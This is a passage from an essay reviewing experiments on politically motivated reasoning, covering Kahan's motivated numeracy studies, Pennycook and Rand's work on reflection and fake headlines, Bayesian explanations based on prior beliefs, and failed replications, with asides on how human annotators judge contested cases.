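According to the Cultural Cognition Project, the 2013 CRT study was a follow-up designed to provide such an experiment. Kahan gave the CRT to 1,750 American adults, then asked them to rate on a six-point scale how much they agreed that the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is.

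Before they answered, Kahan told all the participants that psychologists believe the test measures these qualities. He told a control group nothing else. He told a second group that, in a recent study, people who accept the evidence for climate change had scored higher than people who reject it, which would imply that believers are more open-minded. He told a third group the reverse. The test was the same for all three groups, so anyone who judged it only on its merits should have given it the same rating whichever side had reportedly scored higher.

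| What participants learned about scores | Left-leaning participants' mean rating | Right-leaning participants' mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Climate believers score higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Climate sceptics score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Liberals and conservatives both rated the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) more highly when its results favored their side, and by similar amounts. Kahan found no sign in these ratings that conservatives are more prone to motivated reasoning. Some psychologists had argued that they are, because they are by temperament more dogmatic and less reflective. But conservatives did not score reliably lower on the CRT than liberals, and Republicans scored slightly higher than Democrats.

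To test for amplification, he used a regression to compare partisans who solved none of the three problems with partisans who solved two. Among participants who learned that sceptics score higher, the left-right gap in the probability of calling the test valid was 28 percentage points wider for those who solved two problems (margin of error 19 points). Among participants who learned that believers score higher, it was only 8 points wider (margin of error 11 points), so there may have been no amplification in that group.

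Kahan had not predicted that amplification would appear in only one of the two groups. He suggests that people had often heard climate sceptics called closed-minded but had rarely heard this about believers, and that the text describing the study was dense. Low scorers may have misread the message that believers were closed-minded because it was less familiar.

If that is right, the low scorers seemed fairer than the high scorers only because they had not understood the news well enough to take offence at it. A clearer text would have made them more partisan without improving anyone's reasoning. The result would then suggest that comprehension amplifies bias, but it would be little evidence of whether reflective people work harder to defend their side.

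Prior beliefs could also explain the ratings, since someone who already believes that sceptics are closed-minded has some reason to distrust a test on which sceptics do well.

Kahan is also cautious about his measure, the CRT. The test is hard (only 13% of his participants solved the bat-and-ball problem), and researchers dispute whether it measures a willingness to revise strong beliefs. He leaves open whether people who score high on a direct measure of that willingness would be less biased.

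### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known of the three studies is the 2017 experiment, which gave the motivated numeracy effect its name. Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results and asked what it supported. Some of them read about a new cream for skin rashes. Patients had either used the cream or not, and two weeks later their rash had got better or worse. One version had these numbers:

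| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Participants saw only the four counts in the first two columns and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. The correct answer is that they were more likely to get worse, because about a quarter of the users got worse (75 of 298), compared with about a sixth of the others (21 of 128).

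Most people reach the opposite answer by one of two shortcuts. One is to compare 223 with 107 and conclude that the cream works because twice as many users as non-users got better. But there were also more than twice as many users. If the 298 users had recovered at the same rate as non-users, about 249 would have got better, but only 223 did. The other shortcut is to compare 223 with 75 and conclude that the cream works because most users improved. But an even larger share of non-users improved. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

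A second version swapped the column headings, so that 223 users got worse and 75 got better. The correct answer was now that the cream helps, while the shortcuts suggested that it harms.

The other participants saw the same four numbers presented as data about guns. The rows separated cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public from those that had not, and the columns separated cities where crime had decreased from those where it had increased. There were again two versions with opposite headings. The data suggested that the ban reduced crime in one version, which suited liberal Democrats, and increased it in the other, which suited conservative Republicans. Each participant saw only one of the four tables.

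Overall, 59% of participants got the task wrong. In the skin-cream version, only 48% of the more numerate half answered correctly. Accuracy reached three quarters only among those who had solved at least seven of the nine numeracy problems, roughly the top tenth. Participants' politics made no meaningful difference to their answers about the skin cream.

For the problem about a gun ban, Kahan and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much more likely partisans were to answer correctly when the correct answer fit their politics. The estimated gap was 25 percentage points for partisans who had solved three numeracy problems correctly and 45 points for those who had solved seven.

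Nearly all the growth came from cases where the correct answer fit the person's politics. Highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to be right when the data showed crime increasing under the ban, and highly numerate liberals were 32 points more likely than less numerate ones to be right when the data showed it decreasing. When the correct answer went against their politics, the advantage was only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

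The 20-point estimate has a margin of error of 16 points, so the data are consistent with growth of 4 to 36 points. If about a tenth of the sample solved seven or more numeracy problems, and half of those saw a gun table, only about 55 people provide direct evidence of how very numerate participants read the gun data. Several later studies failed to find the effect.

Kahan and colleagues also found an effect unrelated to party, which they had not anticipated. A person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when the data showed that it reduced crime. The researchers suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to be ineffective. Expectations alone may therefore affect how carefully someone reads a table.

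### How selective effort would widen the gap

Kahan and colleagues argue that the gap grows because people differ in when they bother to calculate. Suppose a conservative and a liberal, both highly numerate, see the version in which 223 cities with a ban had less crime and 75 had more. The correct answer is that the ban made an increase in crime more likely.

1. Both notice the large number first. The quick answer is that the ban reduced crime.
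2. The liberal likes this answer and sees no need to look further. She accepts it and is wrong.
3. The conservative dislikes it. He looks at the table again, works out the proportions and finds that crime was more likely to increase in cities with a ban.
4. He now has an answer that he likes and that is also correct, so he gives it.

A less numerate liberal would make the same mistake as the numerate one. A less numerate conservative would dislike the quick answer as much as a numerate conservative would, but would often fail to find the correct one. Numeracy therefore raises accuracy when the correct answer is welcome and has little effect when it is not. Swapping the headings reverses the results for liberals and conservatives.

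Kahan and colleagues conclude from the less numerate partisans' mistakes that these people were at least trying to read the data. If everyone had ignored the table and given their party's usual answer, less numerate people would have done as well as numerate ones whenever that answer was correct, but they did much worse. In Kunda's terms, they needed a correct calculation as justification and often could not produce one.

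### Motivation to reason

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre accept this mechanism as a plausible explanation but deny that it involves motivated reasoning. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits one's group. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue that the numerate conservative in the example does not do this, because he calculates exactly as he would have for a skin cream and gives the evidence the weight it deserves. His politics gave him a reason to start calculating but did not distort the calculation. They call this motivation to reason.

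The liberal who stops early is a harder case, because she ends up with a false belief that she likes. But she never discovered the evidence against her view, so she did not play it down. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre compare her to someone who avoids a source of information for fear of what it might contain.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a problem with Kahan's explanation of why a numerate partisan stops at the quick answer. He thinks she has no incentive to calculate because that answer does not threaten her. But numerate people often calculate when the data are about a skin cream, which threatens nobody. The philosopher Neil Levy had proposed that capable partisans recognise the correct answer as a threat and suppress their slower thinking. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre reply that she could recognise the threat only by doing the calculation she is supposed to have avoided. They tentatively suggest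 that the topic makes her wary, because she knows that data about guns may bring bad news and prefers not to look too closely. A simpler possibility is that the quick answer agrees with what she already believes, and people seldom check answers that seem obviously right.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that if the mechanism is correct, the motivated numeracy effect is not evidence that people distort evidence to protect their identity. They don't claim to know that the mechanism is correct, because their argument requires only that nobody has ruled it out. They also don't think it rescues the science comprehension thesis, which predicted that the gap would shrink.

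The disagreement is partly about what "motivated reasoning" means. Kunda's broader definition includes the choice of strategy, and checking only unwelcome answers favours the conclusion one wants, so on her definition the liberal who stops early may well be engaged in motivated reasoning. But the difference between distorting evidence and stopping early matters to anyone who wants to reduce the bias, because someone who only stops too soon needs to think for longer, while someone who distorts evidence may distort more of it if she does.

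### If everyone had to calculate

A little algebra shows how much the remedy could do. Let p be the chance that a person answers correctly if she calculates, and q the chance if she takes the quick answer. Let e₁ be the chance that she calculates when the correct answer is congenial, and e₂ the chance when it is uncongenial. Her accuracy is e₁p + (1 − e₁)q on congenial items and e₂p + (1 − e₂)q on uncongenial ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives

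gap = (e₁ − e₂)(p − q)

The first bracket measures how selective her effort is, and the second measures how much she gains from it. As an invented example, suppose that all partisans calculate 90% of the time when the correct answer is congenial, because the quick answer then annoys them, and 30% of the time when the correct answer is uncongenial. Suppose also that the quick answer is right 20% of the time, and that calculating raises this to 80% for numerate people but only 40% for the less numerate.

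| | Congenial | Uncongenial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate, selective effort | 38% | 26% | 12 points |
| More numerate, selective effort | 74% | 38% | 36 points |
| Less numerate, always calculates | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| More numerate, always calculates | 80% | 80% | 0 |

In the first two rows, the gap is three times as large for the numerate as for the less numerate, although both groups are equally selective. The numerate reach the right answer more often when they make an effort, so the same uneven effort produces a larger difference in accuracy. This kind of amplification would therefore not show that able people are more motivated to protect their group.

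In the last two rows everyone calculates every time, and the gap disappears at both levels of numeracy. This result depends on p being the same for welcome and unwelcome answers. If people also distort their calculations, or refuse to believe a result they dislike, some of the gap will remain. Requiring everyone to work out both percentages before answering could therefore separate the two explanations, because skipping the calculation could not cause any remaining gap. Participants in the 2017 experiment could skip the calculation, and Kahan and colleagues inferred who had done so from the pattern of correct answers.

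The equation also explains their pessimism about education. They argue that teaching people to reason better cannot be expected to end conflicts over risk while beliefs remain signs of group loyalty. Better training raises p, and if effort stays selective, a higher p widens the gap. Requiring the same effort on every item changes the other bracket and could narrow the gap even if everyone's loyalties stayed the same.

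A general instruction to think carefully might not have that effect. Suppose numerate partisans follow it only when the quick answer already bothers them. They would then calculate every time the correct answer is congenial, but still only 30% of the time when it is not. Their accuracy would rise from 74% to 80% on congenial items and stay at 38% on uncongenial ones, so the gap would grow from 36 to 42 percentage points.

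No calculation can settle how the annotator should judge the protest. Making her spend a full minute on a verdict she likes would give it as much time as one she dislikes, but she could use that minute to collect the kind of ammunition Taber and Lodge had in mind. The closest equivalent to working out both percentages is a fixed check she must apply to every case, such as writing down how she would judge the same act if the other side had done it. Even then she might invent a difference between the two cases, and a skilled reasoner would probably invent a more convincing one.

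## The view that thinking corrects errors and the role of prior beliefs

If Kahan is right, thinking harder about a political question is most likely to backfire for partisans who reason well. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand disagree. They think people get political facts wrong mainly because they accept the first answer that comes to mind, and that most would do better if they thought for longer. They call this the classical reasoning account, because psychologists had long assumed that effortful thinking corrects intuitive mistakes, as it does when people work out the price of the ball in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). People who think more analytically are also less inclined to believe in conspiracy theories and the paranormal. Kahan accepts that reasoning improves beliefs on questions that don't divide the parties, so the dispute is about the questions that do.

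### Reflective people and false headlines

Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, tested the two accounts on political news. They showed 802 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines formatted as Facebook posts. A third of the headlines suited Democrats, a third suited Republicans and the rest were not political. The false ones included one about a Pennsylvania court granting the authority to remove Donald Trump from office and one about Hillary Clinton being drunk on election night. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline and then took a seven-question version of the CRT. A second study tested 2,644 people on 24 political headlines, almost half of them new.

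Pennycook and Rand argued that if reflection serves partisanship, reflective Clinton and Trump supporters should be more likely than unreflective ones to believe false headlines that favor their own party. The table shows the correlations between CRT scores and accuracy ratings.

| | False, suits own side | False, suits other side | True, suits own side | True, suits other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
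| Clinton supporters, first study | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Trump supporters, first study | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Clinton supporters, second study | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Trump supporters, second study | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

No correlation in the first column is positive. Reflective people were more sceptical of false headlines even when the headlines suited them, although the correlation for Trump supporters in the first study was too small to distinguish from zero. This also counts against the idea that skilled partisans stop thinking once they have an answer they like. If they did, people with high CRT scores should have been no more sceptical than others of false headlines that suited them.

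The researchers then examined the 44 political headlines one at a time. People with higher CRT scores gave lower ratings to implausible headlines and higher ratings to plausible ones, regardless of how well a headline fitted their politics. They seem to have judged whether a story was likely. That works well against false news, which is often outlandish, but it might not help with plausible falsehoods.

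Pennycook and Rand also found that participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suited their politics, and took this as further evidence against motivated reasoning. This evidence is weak, because a person can tell true from false quite well among such headlines and still believe too many of them.

The table even shows a slight sign of amplification. In every row, the average of the two correlations for a person's own side is between 0.025 and 0.04 higher than the average of the two for the other side. So as CRT scores rose, belief in congenial headlines rose a little relative to belief in uncongenial ones. The differences are tiny, and correlations are only a rough substitute for regression slopes, but Sultan and colleagues found the same tendency in their much larger pool of experiments.

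The link between CRT scores and telling true headlines from false ones held after controlling for age, gender, education and conservatism. In the first study, it also held for headlines that participants had not seen before. But this is evidence about ability rather than thinking time.

### A fast answer, then a free one

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, therefore varied the thinking itself. They used the two-response method, which asks each person about the same headline twice:

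1. The participant memorises a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid. Holding the pattern in mind uses up some of the mental capacity that deliberation needs.
2. A headline appears, and the participant has seven seconds to say whether it accurately describes something that really happened. Seven seconds was the average time people had needed to read a headline in an earlier test.
3. The same headline appears again, with no dots to remember and no time limit, and the participant answers again.

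Of the 1,635 participants, 623 judged non-political headlines in a preliminary test and 1,012 judged 16 political ones. Some people in each group answered only once, with no limits. Their answers help show whether giving a rushed first answer affects the second.

People were better at telling true non-political headlines from false ones on their second answer. The same was true of political headlines, where reconsidering reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. In both answers, people believed headlines that suited their politics more than those that didn't, by about the same margin.

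Reflection corrected mistakes but did not detectably change the partisan gap. Kahan's theory predicts that the gap would grow, and there was no sign of that. The title "lazy, not biased" doesn't fit this result well either, since people were biased and the extra thought did not detectably reduce the bias. On the scale of the statistical model, the gap was 0.21 and the estimated change was 0.004, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.17, so the data are still compatible with a fairly large change in either direction.

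The people who answered only once believed fewer false uncongenial headlines, and more true ones, than those who had first given a rushed answer. There was no such difference for congenial headlines. If moral judgments work the same way, a developer who collects a quick label before a considered one may make the considered one worse.

It isn't clear that they work the same way. A reader who thinks about the headline on Trump's removal may remember that a court can't simply dismiss a president and conclude that the headline is false, but the annotator judging the protesters in the road has no comparable fact to remember.

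Even on political questions where facts are relevant, extra thought may achieve little without new information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments on party cues, which tell people which party supports a policy. The cues had less influence on people who received information about the policy, but effortful thinking alone did not reduce that influence.

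### Party loyalty or prior belief

Ben Tappin, working with Pennycook and Rand, argues that the usual experiments confound party loyalty with prior beliefs. This objection to Kahan does not depend on whether thinking corrects errors. Democrats and Republicans differ in what they already believe about the facts as well as in their loyalties, because they have read different things and trust different people.

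In a classic experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies of whether it deters crime, one supporting each side. Both groups found the results and methods of the study on their own side more convincing. They also reported that their beliefs had shifted further toward that side, so by their own account the two groups ended up further apart.

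Haidt reads the experiment as evidence of motivated reasoning, but prior beliefs could also explain the results. When the researchers changed a study's conclusion, they changed both how welcome and how surprising it was. A supporter of the death penalty who was already confident that executions deter murder would be surprised as well as displeased by a study finding that they don't, and a surprising result is some reason to suspect a faulty method.

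Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, call this design outcome switching. Kahan's gun tables and his experiment on the validity of the CRT both use it. Random assignment makes the groups alike before they read the evidence, but it can't ensure that the conclusion affects them only through their motives. Experiments with party cues have a similar flaw, because an endorsement is also information. A voter who thinks her party usually backs good policies has some reason to think better of a policy when she learns her party backs it.

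### How Bayesians would rate the studies

A Bayesian revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. Let H be the claim that the death penalty deters murder. Suppose that Ann and Ben are both Bayesians, and that Ann gives H a probability of 90% while Ben gives it 10%. Both read a study that concludes H is false. They think the study is equally likely to be reliable or worthless, where a reliable study reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time and a worthless one does so 50% of the time.

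Ann first works out how likely a reliable study would be to report not-H. It could do so correctly, if H is false, or by mistake, if H is true:

P(report | reliable) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

A worthless study would report not-H half the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that this study is reliable:

P(reliable | report) = (0.5 × 0.18) / (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.26

For Ben, a reliable study would report not-H with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the same rule gives him about 62% confidence that the study is reliable. Ann ends with 26%, though neither of them cares what the answer is. If the study had reported H, the two figures would be reversed. People reason the same way when they doubt a bathroom scale that shows half their usual weight.

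The example also suggests why better reasoners might look more partisan. A careless reader who never compares the study with her other beliefs would keep her estimate of its reliability at 50% whatever it reported. A perfect Bayesian with Ann's beliefs would give 62% to a study that agrees with her and 26% to one that doesn't, a gap of 36 points. In the regression, b3 would be positive even without motivated reasoning.

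But the example does not reproduce the polarization that Lord and his colleagues reported. After reading the study, Ann and Ben both move towards the evidence, with Ann's confidence in H falling from 90% to 79% and Ben's from 10% to about 5%. If they then read a second, independent study of the same kind that reports H, Ann returns to 90% and Ben to 10%, so the mixed evidence leaves them no further apart than they were at the start. A study reporting not-H would make Ann more confident of H only if she thought such a report more likely if H were true than if it were false, perhaps because she thinks the researchers are lying. Prior beliefs therefore explain lopsided ratings of evidence much more easily than they explain polarization.

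Later researchers replicated the lopsided ratings more successfully than the polarization. In four studies by Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), participants' evaluations of essays on two controversial issues were substantially biased towards their existing views. On capital punishment, participants reported that their attitudes had polarized, and the effect was generally stronger among those with extreme attitudes. However, these reports may not match how much their attitudes actually changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) counts a change as genuine polarization only if someone moves from a moderate position to a more extreme one, which excludes people who start out neutral and form a moderate opinion. Polarization in this sense occurred but was infrequent.

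Prior beliefs can also bias people when loyalty plays no part. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Checking a surprising claim more closely is sensible. But most arguments have flaws, and a person who looks for them mainly on one side will find more there. She makes a mistake if she then compares the two sides as though she had searched both equally.

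Prior beliefs don't easily explain some evidence of backlash. *The Fairest Test*, a researcher's account of a recent experiment, describes counterarguments tailored to issues each participant cared deeply about. Mildly worded counterarguments made people less certain of their views, while vitriolic ones polarized them. An insulting tone may justify giving an argument less weight, but it doesn't justify moving further from its conclusion, so some motive was probably involved.

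### Experiments that measured prior beliefs

Researchers need to know what each person believed beforehand and how strong the new evidence was to tell whether able reasoners are biased or merely Bayesian. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) measured prior beliefs and fixed the strength of the evidence. They asked 501 Americans how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. Half the statements favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. One was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Trump. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was correct two times out of three. They later judged all the statements again.

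Bayes' rule gives the answer an unbiased person should reach. Someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should end at 75%. Political bias would mean moving too far after welcome messages or not far enough after unwelcome ones.

People with higher CRT scores ended closer to the Bayesian answer (a rank correlation of −0.20 between score and size of error). They also responded more to welcome messages, and less to unwelcome ones, than low scorers did. This difference was statistically significant and counts as amplification in the regression. But the low scorers were biased against their own side, moving too far after unwelcome messages and not far enough after welcome ones. This reverse bias was mostly absent among high scorers. A positive b3 can therefore mean that bias toward one's own side rises from below zero to about zero as scores increase, which is an improvement.

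In a second experiment, with 1,004 people, the researchers did not tell participants how often the messages were correct. Participants estimated this, and the researchers used each person's estimate to calculate the Bayesian answer. On average, people changed their beliefs less than their estimates warranted. High scorers again came closer to the Bayesian answer, and they responded similarly to welcome and unwelcome messages.

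These experiments gave participants little opportunity for motivated reasoning. As Tappin and colleagues point out, the statements were partisan but did not concern entrenched disputes such as gun control. A one-word message also has no method to criticise, so participants who wanted to dismiss it could say only that it might be one of the incorrect messages. People have many more ways to resist a real study or a moral argument.

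*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* returned to the kind of experiment Kahan had used. In three studies, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured participants' prior factual beliefs and statistically separated the effect of those beliefs from the effect of political identity. Cognitive sophistication fairly consistently magnified the effect of prior beliefs, but the researchers found no evidence that it magnified the effect of identity. Bago, Rand and Pennycook later used the same distinction to study the effect of thinking time in an experiment on climate arguments.

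Identity still affected people's reasoning after the researchers controlled for prior beliefs. So the measured prior beliefs may explain why the partisan gap grows with ability, but they do not explain the whole gap. The rest may come from loyalty, or from prior beliefs that the questions missed, since a few survey answers can't capture everything a person thinks she knows about gun control.

### Where the prior beliefs came from

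Someone who defends the motivated reasoning explanation can reply that motives may have shaped the prior beliefs. Ann may be 90% sure that executions deter murder because she has spent years among people who expect her to think so, and has judged their arguments leniently. She could then respond to a new study exactly as Bayes' rule requires and still be biased, because her starting belief was biased. In that case, researchers who hold prior beliefs constant remove part of the effect they are looking for.

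Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, acknowledge that people who are confident because they want to be respond to new information in much the same way as people who are confident because they have good evidence. To tell the two apart, Little and Nunnari vary the order of the information. A Bayesian should reach the same belief from the same information, whatever order it came in. But if learning that her party supports a policy gives a voter a motive to like it, this should distort how she reads later arguments and not those she has already read.

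Their first experiment used real US ballot propositions. Participants learned which party's politicians supported a proposition either before or after reading reasons for or against it. An endorsement from their own party influenced how they intended to vote more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. But the endorsement had no more influence when participants saw it before the reasons, so there was no sign that it changed how they read them.

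In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari used no party endorsements and instead randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against. Among those who knew their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side in advance apparently changed how people took in the information. This supports Haidt's comparison of the moral reasoner to a lawyer, at least for people who have been assigned a side.

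The order test detects only motives that arise during the experiment, so it can't show that Ann reached her 90% without bias. Still, anyone who makes the reply about prior beliefs gives up an important part of the case against reflection. If loyalty biased Ann's belief years ago, thinking harder today makes her apply that belief more consistently but doesn't create the bias. Her judgments may look more partisan, but urging her to set her loyalties aside while she reads would not help much. Good evidence about deterrence might help, since she moved towards the evidence even in the Bayesian example.

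### Coherence with moral principles

Moral verdicts depend on both principles and factual beliefs, and people often reflect to make their verdicts consistent with both. The philosopher John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person has adjusted her principles and her verdicts on particular cases in light of each other until they fit together. Reflection that makes verdicts more coherent in this way may be working as it should, even when it widens the gap between partisans.

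Suppose the annotator thinks disruption is easier to excuse the more harm the protesters are trying to prevent. She also believes that climate change will kill many people and that a new fuel tax will hurt hardly anyone. She reads about two otherwise identical road blockades, one by climate activists and one by opponents of the tax, and quickly rates each 4 out of 7 for acceptability. Then she thinks about what each group was trying to prevent and changes the ratings to 5 and 3. The new two-point gap favours her political side, but she has only applied a principle that doesn't depend on which side is protesting. An annotator with the same principle and the opposite factual beliefs would reach the opposite ratings.

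Coherence alone does not make either of them right. Their factual beliefs may be wrong, and no Bayesian benchmark can establish whether the principle is sound. People can also choose a principle because it leads to the verdict they want. If the annotator adopted hers only after noticing that it excused the climate activists, she was rationalizing, although her final ratings would be the same either way.

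A developer could learn more by asking annotators about their principles and factual beliefs before they see any cases. The developer could also use matched pairs in which the protesters' party changes but their cause does not, such as two blockades against the closure of the same hospital, one by local Democrats and one by local Republicans. The annotator's principle about preventing harm gives her no reason to rate the two blockades differently, so if the gap between her ratings grew as she reflected, coherence with that principle could not explain it.

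## Whether more able reasoners are more partisan

Kahan predicts that the partisan gap grows with reasoning skill, whereas Pennycook and Rand expect skilled reasoners to do better regardless of which side the correct answer favours. The main experimental evidence for Kahan's prediction is the motivated numeracy effect, which Kahan and colleagues found with data on a gun ban. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment in several countries. In 2023 Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had reproduced the effect, six that had failed to do so, and three that had found mixed results.

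A count like this can mislead because experiments with few participants often miss real effects. Kahan raised this objection to one of the earliest failures.

### An early failure and Kahan's reply

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, gave students a series of tables like Kahan's. The students showed motivated reasoning, but the numerate ones showed no more of it than the others. Ballarini and Sloman reported in the abstract that they had failed to replicate Kahan's effect.

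*Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, reproduces an email exchange in which Kahan objected that the study had too few participants and that they differed too little in numeracy and politics. Cristina Ballarini agreed that "replication" had been the wrong word. Steven Sloman stood by the report. He pointed out that each student had solved more problems than Kahan's participants had, and said that he and Ballarini had expected to see Kahan's result but found the opposite.

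Mark Brandt explains in a guest post on Kahan's website that the extra problems give a better measure of how each student responds to different tables. But testing whether bias grows with numeracy requires comparing students with one another, and there were only 66 of them, of whom 1% were conservative. Brandt concludes that the study provides little evidence for or against the effect.

A reader's comment under the blog post uses an example from the methodologists Robert Rosenthal and Ralph Rosnow to show how easily a small study can seem to contradict a larger one. Jones tests 60 people and finds a significant difference between two groups (t = 2.21, p = 0.03). (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if there were no real effect.) Smith repeats the study with 20 people, finds no significant difference (t = 1.19, p = 0.25) and reports a failure to replicate. Yet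 if each study had two equal groups, the estimated differences are almost identical, at about 0.58 and 0.56 standard deviations, and Smith's is not significant because the sample was smaller.

Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters replied in 2017 with *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are greatly exaggerated*. They argued, according to Stagnaro and colleagues, that a fair test needs a large sample representative of Americans, and that small samples of whoever is easy to recruit might explain the failed replications. The standard is reasonable, but the original experiment barely meets it, because so few highly numerate people read its gun tables.

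### Larger experiments

Later experiments were much larger than Ballarini and Sloman's. The one success was *I'll see it when I believe it* (Nurse and Grant, 2020), which tested Australians on climate change. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated Kahan's experiment after publicly committing to an analysis plan, which stopped them from picking a favourable one afterwards. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, used tables about the pandemic. Two other teams tested Americans on several disputed policies and Swedes on refugees.

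| Experiment | Participants | Topic | Did the gap grow with numeracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse and Grant | Australians | Climate change risk | Yes |
| American experiment on several policies | 1,202 | Guns, health care, welfare, climate change | No (p > 0.20) |
| Persson and colleagues | 3,000 | Gun ban | Not in general |
| Swedish experiment | 1,015 | Refugees and crime | No, and in one version it tended to shrink (p = 0.066) |
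| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 Americans | Covid measures | No (odds ratio 1.05) |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Five policies | No (estimate 0.002, p = 0.94) |

Researchers describe the preregistered replication differently. Maguire and colleagues, who include Persson himself, say it found no evidence that bias grows with numeracy. Stagnaro and colleagues list it among the mixed results, and Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, call its findings inconsistent. On any of these readings, a direct replication with almost three times as many people as the original study did not clearly reproduce the effect.

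In the American experiment on several policies, each participant solved six problems, four of them political, at one of three levels of difficulty. People were more accurate when the answer suited their politics, at every level of difficulty and regardless of numeracy. But the sample leaned left and was more numerate than Kahan's. The researchers had also mistakenly designed the tables so that comparing the two numbers in a single row always led to the right answer, which was not true of Kahan's tables.

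The mistake makes the experiment a poor test of Kahan's explanation. If the quick answer is usually correct, calculating improves accuracy little, so selective effort should produce hardly any gap (p − q is close to zero in the equation for selective effort). Since a gap appeared even on the easy tables, something other than selective calculation must have been making people partisan.

The Swedish researchers compared people who felt more like Swedes with those who felt more like world citizens. One version of their table showed crime rising in Norwegian communities that had taken in refugees, and the other showed it falling. The two groups differed by about 20 percentage points in both versions. When the table showed crime rising, which suited the nationally minded group, that group's advantage shrank by about 4.3 points with each extra numeracy question answered correctly. When it showed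 crime falling, numeracy made no detectable difference to the gap. The decrease in the advantage was not quite significant in the main analysis, but it was when the researchers used the whole scale of national feeling instead of splitting people into two groups.

Maguire and colleagues ran their experiment in the week before the 2020 US presidential election. Participants read a table on lockdowns, masks, vaccine side effects or the drug hydroxychloroquine. The researchers expected Democrats and Republicans to interpret the tables differently, but they found no partisan gap on any of the topics and no sign of one among numerate people.

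This is weaker evidence against amplification than it looks, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.81 to 1.37 per numeracy question, and a ratio of 1.37 would compound to about 3.5 over four questions. But the experiment shows how much expectations can matter even without party loyalty. Some participants read a table comparing how common a dry cough was in Covid patients and in flu patients. Whatever the table showed, 86% answered that it was more common with Covid, so 84% were right when the data agreed with this expectation and only 9% when the data contradicted it.

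The Australian success could be a real exception, perhaps because climate change divides Australians in some special way, or it could be luck. If the effect did not exist, and each of the ten experiments in the 2023 count had a 2.5% chance of finding a significant effect in the predicted direction, the chance of at least one success would be about 22%.

### A test on a national sample

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to meet Kahan and Peters's objections. In January 2022, they recruited participants from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC builds by randomly sampling the US population. They first checked with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough.

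Each participant was randomly assigned one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They stated their position on it and answered nine numeracy questions. Then they read a table comparing cities that had adopted a relevant policy with cities that had not, and said whether the policy had increased or decreased an outcome, such as gun deaths. The table used the same four numbers as the original experiment, and the answer those numbers supported was randomized.

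The partisan gap of 9.3 percentage points did not grow with numeracy, either among liberal Democrats or among conservative Republicans.

On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the results leaned in the opposite direction from his. The gap was 19.2 points among people below the median in numeracy and 1.9 points among those above it, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.089). Only taxation resembled the original result, and that trend was not significant either (p = 0.069). Each topic had only about 470 readers, fewer than saw a gun table in the original experiment, so the five topics together are stronger evidence than either of these results alone.

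Most of Kahan and Peters's objections do not apply to this study. Its sample was twice the size of the original, and since nobody was assigned to a skin-cream table, about four times as many people read a political one. The panel covered the full range of American politics and probably the relevant range of numeracy too. If scores were distributed as in the original sample, about 235 very numerate people read a political table, compared with about 55 in the original. Brandt's complaint about repeated problems does not apply either, because each person saw only one table.

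Kahan could still argue that the effect was real when he first reported it in 2013 but had faded by 2022, or that it is specific to guns. Neither explanation would support the general claim that skilled reasoners are more partisan on any issue that divides the parties.

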